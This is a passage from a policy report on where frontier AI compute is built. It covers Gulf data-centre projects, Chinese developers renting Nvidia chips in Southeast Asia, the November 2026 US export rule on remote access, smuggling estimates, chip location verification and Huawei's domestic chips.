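Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt project. Four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of one campus. Officials were also considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said work was going as planned, and the first phase has gone ahead. As of December 2025, that phase was due to be ready by the third quarter of 2026.

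The damage to the business case may last longer. According to Just Security, three modest assumptions would make a data centre in the UAE return less than one in the United States: a six-month delay, construction costs 10% higher (excluding computing equipment), and war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost each year. Amazon's Gulf customers still had disrupted service in September. That month, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues found in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that local investors were undeterred but international ones were split, with some preferring to wait.

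### Why developers build there

Cheap power is the usual explanation, but it saves less than one might expect. In 2024 American industrial customers paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, while Saudi Arabia's industrial tariff was just under 5 cents. For a 200-megawatt site running all year, a difference of 3 cents is worth about $53 million:

200,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.03 ≈ $53 million

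Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi at $7.6 billion. The saving is therefore about 0.7% of that cost each year, and war insurance at 0.5% would cancel out most of it.

Getting power quickly matters more, because chips lose value while they wait for a connection. In 2024 the main utility in northern Virginia warned that large new data centres could wait up to seven years. Developers have avoided such queues by building in Texas or by installing their own gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis. Even before the war, the Gulf's lead was small on average. According to Just Security, a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months to connect in the UAE and about two years in the United States. Gulf power is also limited. The full Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage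 faces its biggest test yet*.

Local consent may become a bigger difference between the Gulf and the United States. Gulf governments can provide land, power and permits for a project they back without putting it to a local vote. In the United States, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states on 3 November 2026 (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI announced a "community compact" that promised to change how it builds (Combs, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*, 2026). The votes cannot explain deals made in May 2025, but they could send later projects abroad. Voters complained about electricity bills, water and pollution, so a developer that left for this reason would be avoiding planning rules rather than AI safety rules.

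Capital is the clearest attraction. G42 probably owns the chips that OpenAI will use in Abu Dhabi, which spares OpenAI much of the cost. Gulf state funds are also major investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026. In November, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A company that needs this much money has good reason to build where its investors want it to.

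No developer is publicly known to have given AI safety rules as its reason for building in the Gulf. A company with that motive might keep quiet about it, but the timing makes this explanation unlikely. In May 2025 OpenAI had almost no such rules to escape, because neither California nor the federal government had a frontier AI law in force, and training in Abu Dhabi would not have freed it from the EU's AI Act for models it sold in Europe.

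### Control and bargaining power

These projects can be read as extending American control. American companies designed the chips, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE. BIS decides which Emirati companies may buy them, and under its November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export status. This power continues after the first chips arrive, because a host that lost access to new ones would soon fall behind. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years.

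On the other reading, the hosts gain power over the United States as their capacity grows. Nobody can recall the chips, and OpenAI would find it hard to replace a site that served a large share of its users. If Stargate UAE reaches 1,000 megawatts in 2028, it will hold about twice as much compute as Abilene does now. The UAE could then resist new American conditions, or offer its own terms to developers who disliked rules elsewhere. Just Security argues that the July rule gave away control over compute for very little in return, since the UAE made no publicly known new security commitments.

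For now the evidence supports the first reading. The UAE has 200 megawatts of new buildings and depends on American companies for both its chips and its main customer. It won much looser rules in July 2026, but only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42 by then, so its influence cannot have come from installed compute. Its investments in the United States and its support in the war are more likely reasons. Just Security adds that the UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42, had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy.

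The April 2027 deadline will test how much control the US still has. If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by then, BIS will have to decide whether to keep licensing chip exports to them. They will probably hold far more chips by that point than they did when BIS set the condition.

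## Southeast Asia: Chinese developers on American chips

Chinese developers have moved large training runs abroad, which no American or European developer is publicly known to have done. They moved because of export controls on chips, not because of a compute threshold at home. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese companies have rented them in Malaysia, Indonesia and elsewhere. These rentals show how easily training can move when a developer has a strong reason, and how far a government that controls the chips can prevent it.

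### What Chinese companies rent

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes the best-known deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train models for finance and science. Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, trained their latest large language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Outside the region, Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider to use 15,000 B200 Blackwell chips.

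ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much of China's compute comes from such rentals, converting every chip into H100s of equal rated speed:

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |

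By this count, rentals make up about 36% of the total. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates their share at 23% in 2026 and perhaps 32% in 2027 (cited in Garcia Herrero 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). Nobody outside the cloud companies knows the true number. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

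ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over such a long distance. That is hard to reconcile with what Alibaba and ByteDance have done, and distance matters little for training. A bigger obstacle is that the chips are spread across many sites, so a single training run cannot easily use them all.

### Why renting was legal

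Export controls were written for things that cross borders. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that a company supplying computing power over a network was not exporting anything (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Malaysian provider could import Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese customer because the chips stayed in Malaysia.

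A Chinese company needed a licence to own the same chips in Malaysia, even if it bought them through a foreign subsidiary, because the controls depend on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. BIS issued guidance on overseas subsidiaries in May 2026, but Chinese companies could still rent chips in someone else's data centre.

Buying chips was not completely ruled out either. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) said the agency would review licence applications for certain chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. But ChinaTalk found that orders for Nvidia's H200, one of the better chips, were stuck in "regulatory limbo".

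BIS could have restricted rentals earlier by attaching conditions to chip export licences, as it did in the Gulf, but it seldom used this power. Tan suggests this may have been deliberate, since rentals earned money for American companies, let Washington observe Chinese AI work and gave it something it could later threaten to cut off.

### Closing the route

The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would treat remote access as an export, so BIS could regulate cloud services directly. Two Republicans and two Democrats back the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In early December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed the bill among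 upcoming legislation.

BIS acted sooner, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for a BIS rule. The rule leaves the old opinion on cloud computing partly in place and instead regulates the chips used to provide the service.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. A Singapore company with a Chinese ultimate parent counts as Chinese, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and exporters to check their customers' direct and indirect owners. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison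 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator that imports chips for other customers and later uses them to serve Chinese customers also needs a licence.

The limit applies to the combined power of the chips, however long the customer uses them. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Training runs typically reach about 40% of a chip's rated speed. At that rate 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, so reaching the EU's threshold would take:

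10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 385 days

ChinaTalk counts one B200 as 2.5 H100s. Applying that figure to the two known deals gives:

| Chips | H100 equivalents | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's limit | 760 | 13 months | More than 10 years |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 5,750 | 7 weeks | 17 months |
| Tencent, Japan | 37,500 | 8 days | 11 weeks |

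Tencent's row is based on the assumption that all its chips could work on one run. The limit is far below what a frontier run needs, and Garcia Herrero notes that it covers almost any AI data centre. It will apply to much fine-tuning and everyday use of models, as well as the training it is meant to restrict.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions", so an operator that ignores the deadline keeps its chips but may not get more. Many Chinese customers have contracts for five to seven years. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier rentals contestable.

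A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips will be sent on from them. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption does not cover the limit on Chinese customers. Oracle, for example, can import chips into Malaysia without a licence, but would need one if the chips were for a large cluster rented to ByteDance.

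The limit exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. ByteDance runs some of the largest of these. The same chips can train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is running, which is hard to check.

Besides its threats against countries that tolerate evasion, BIS could put the companies involved on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

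The rule still doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because selling a chip to one of them is not an export and so needs no BIS licence. Nanos and colleagues confirm that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap.

### The first weeks

Suppliers and lenders reacted before the 90 days were up. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers they could not deliver existing orders, and that banks paused loans. Some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips.

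Malaysia has the most at stake. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is one anonymous person's guess, and some of those contracts were speculative anyway, because operators had reserved electricity early to lock in the price. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working capacity in the four countries has Chinese owners or tenants, or 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese.

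The Malaysian government has chosen to cooperate. Shortly before BIS published the rule, the government said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related companies. Malaysia's trade ministry then had data centre operators told not to host or serve any of the seven.

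The main loss for Chinese developers is training capacity. Garcia Herrero reports that about two-thirds of the compute they rent abroad comes from Southeast Asia, and thinks that without access to advanced chips they could take longer to catch up with American developers.

### Objections to the rule

BIS may not have the staff to enforce the rule. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that checking hardware shipments was already stretching BIS. Tan recommends concentrating on blacklisted companies and on clusters big enough to train frontier models. BIS instead set the limit as low as 760 H100s, so it will have many more licence applications to read.

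Customers can also hide their identities behind shell companies. Issues' *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites Shenzhen University's use of restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud as an example of how little the government sees. This came out only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. The fellow wants know-your-customer rules for cloud providers. Such checks would not expose every shell company, but a customer renting thousands of chips for months is harder to disguise than a bank account.

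The diplomatic risk is more serious. When the United States extended its export controls to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need for magnets. The two governments suspended both measures, but Garcia Herrero notes that the truce ends on 10 January 2027. Host countries could also turn to Chinese chips. Tan replies that Chinese suppliers have very few to export for now, and Malaysia's response so far suggests that it cares more about access to Nvidia chips than about Chinese tenants.

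Tan also warns that cutting off rentals could deprive the United States of intelligence, because American agencies can legally collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers. But Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in other countries for this reason. If so, the rentals that BIS has restricted were less useful for intelligence. The rule still lets Chinese companies rent in the United States, where the government can see the most.

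### Smuggled chips

A rule on rentals doesn't address chips smuggled into China. ChinaTalk reports that CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% range from about 17,500 to 780,000. CNAS assigned a range to each uncertain quantity, then simulated the total many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. ChinaTalk used a similar method for 2025 and estimated the equivalent of 312,000 H100s. Its estimate had been 240,000 before news of a single alleged plot involving $2.6 billion of chips, so the estimates depend heavily on which cases become public.

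SemiAnalysis starts from the supply chain and compares the number of chips made with the number in known data centres. Nanos and colleagues conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be roughly a million H100s. That is more than twice ChinaTalk's estimated total for all years, but within ChinaTalk's range.

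Nanos and colleagues' public evidence is a gap in trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. The trade category also includes ordinary servers. But they argue that AI chips must account for a good part of the gap, because the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary ones.

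They find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips. The statistics are therefore stronger evidence of large-scale smuggling than of the full 1.5 gigawatts, an estimate that also depends on SemiAnalysis's private data.

A million H100s would be only about 5% of the world's AI compute, based on the Epoch AI estimate that ChinaTalk uses. They could still complete more than a dozen training runs of 10^26 operations each in three months if they were gathered in one place. ChinaTalk doubts that smuggled chips would be easy to gather and run, since Nvidia would not repair them.

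### Chips that report where they are

CNAS and IFP have proposed location verification to make smuggling easier to detect. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round-trip time sets a maximum distance. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China.

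A slow response proves much less than a fast one, because network congestion can also cause it. Someone who extracted a chip's key could fake its responses from elsewhere, and chips already sold would need a software update that their owners might refuse. The method also doesn't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia training a model for a Chinese company would pass every check. The method's main value would be to give BIS's few inspectors a short list of chips to look for.

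CNAS researchers have also described chips that would stop working unless their owners regularly renewed a digital licence. Such licences would let the United States disable chips after export, which it cannot do now, but foreign buyers would have good reason to distrust the chips.

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require location verification on exported AI chips. In November 2026 lawmakers were trying to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

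### Chinese-made chips

American control over chips would matter much less if China could make enough good ones. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of Chinese-made compute. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. By ChinaTalk's conversion, those chips would equal about 460,000 H100s, less than half the compute at OpenAI's site in Abilene.

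Garcia Herrero puts the performance of two other chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, at 55% to 75% below the H100's. The H100 is already old, and the two chips would deliver only about 10% to 18% of a B200's performance. These comparisons use rated speeds, and ChinaTalk questions whether Chinese chips reach theirs in practice.

Huawei's Ascend chips can train large models. Huawei reported in *Pangu Ultra* (2025) that it had trained a 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of them. By the usual formula, the training took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold and about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's.

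Nvidia has long argued that export controls help Huawei by handing it the Chinese market, and Tan warns that restrictions on rentals could push Beijing to become self-sufficient sooner. Beijing has pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. But it was subsidising its chip industry years before the 2022 controls, and the United States and its allies also restrict the machines needed to make advanced chips. Huawei competes with phone and car companies for the limited capacity of SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer. The controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips more than supply, since Chinese developers were still renting Nvidia chips abroad in 2026.

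The shortage also limits exports. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but the government quickly distanced itself from it. Earlier that month, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. A country that wanted to host frontier training without American permission would need at least tens of thousands of these chips, and Huawei cannot yet make enough for its customers in China.
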